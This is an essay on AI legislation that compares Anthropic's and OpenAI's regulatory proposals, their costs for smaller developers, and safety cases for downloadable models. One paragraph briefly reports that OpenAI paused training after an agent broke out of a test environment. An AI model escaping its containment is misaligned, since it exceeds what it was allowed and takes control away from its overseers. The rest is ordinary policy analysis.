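On 30 November 2026 Amodei published five principles for AI legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that the essay warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves. A week later Amodei answered critics on X, according to the Chinese news report 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). He admitted that Anthropic should not have presented the leaked draft as if it were a complete bill, and that the part overriding state laws was too broad. He said Anthropic would support:

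- internal risk assessments
- mandatory testing and audits
- outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees
- waiting periods to slow down AI systems' role in building their successors
- delaying or stopping a release when the safety risk is too great.

He also wanted federal law to set mainly a minimum standard, so that states could be stricter.

These measures would cost followers more than the leaked draft would. A company with 50 employees would find it much harder to accommodate a team of outside evaluators than a company with thousands. A waiting period that applied only to developers whose AI systems did much of their research would mostly slow the leaders and help others catch up. If it applied to every frontier developer, a newcomer would have to pay its staff through each wait without income from an older model.

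OpenAI's leaders made a different proposal on the same day. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Sam Altman and Brockman want AI developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. The limits would loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would enforce it, or what would happen to a developer that ignored it.

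OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power" and that, without shared rules, cautious developers would fall behind. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models in September after an agent broke out of a test environment. The company says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI therefore has a commercial reason to want its rivals to accept the same restraint.

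This proposal would place almost no burden on a follower until it reached a capability limit. Suppose the limit is 100 on some scale, the leader is at 100 and a follower is at 80. The follower can catch up while the leader works out how to show that its safeguards are adequate. The follower will then need to show the same thing, but may be able to copy the leader's approach.

The limits could still protect established developers in other ways. Newcomers often win customers by offering a better model, and a limit would prevent them from doing so until they could afford the required safeguards. If every developer stopped at the same limit, those with the most customers, data centres and money for advertising would have an advantage. And if the leading companies decided who had adequate safeguards, they would have the kind of power over competitors that a regulator is supposed to prevent.

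The proposals would therefore affect followers quite differently:

| Proposal | Likely fixed cost for a developer behind the leaders |
|---|---|
| Accepted safety case for each model | High, unless it can reuse the leaders' arguments |
| Approval before training and before release | High, with two waits, though subsidies could pay part of it |
| FRONTIER Act | The price of evaluation, which may be higher because evaluators need a licence |
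| Anthropic's leaked draft | Low, because evaluators need no licence |
| Amodei's five measures | Moderate to high, depending on the waiting period and who is covered |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Low until it reaches a limit, then possibly high |

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Users can then run the model on their own computers, retrain it and remove its safeguards. The developer can't monitor them, correct a fault in their copies or take the model back.

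This rules out many of the arguments a company with a closed model could make. In the example from Buhl and colleagues, an AI assistant watches for people misusing the model and alerts a member of staff, which is impossible on a computer the developer doesn't control. The developer of a downloadable model would mostly have to argue that it is too weak to cause a catastrophe, and would need to leave a much larger margin for later improvements. The developer of a closed model can prepare a new safety case after a year or withdraw the model, but people will still be improving downloaded copies in five years.

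For a weak model, a safety case requirement would mean extra testing. For a model with dangerous capabilities, the developer might be unable to produce an acceptable argument however much it spent, so the requirement would effectively ban releasing the weights. This may be the right result if the danger is real, because a small developer's model can do as much harm as a large one's. But it would also protect companies that sell closed models, since free models limit what they can charge.

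Start-ups that build products on downloadable models would lose too, even if the law never applied to them. Buhl and colleagues don't count companies that only build on someone else's model as frontier developers, so these start-ups wouldn't have to write safety cases. But they might have to buy access from one of the leaders instead of using a free model.

A regulator could limit this harm by letting developers release weights without a full safety case when their models are clearly weaker than ones already available to download. It would still have to check that the new model wasn't more dangerous in some particular way, such as helping with biological weapons. Every company that used the model unchanged could then rely on one accepted argument, which would spread the cost much more widely than a closed developer could.
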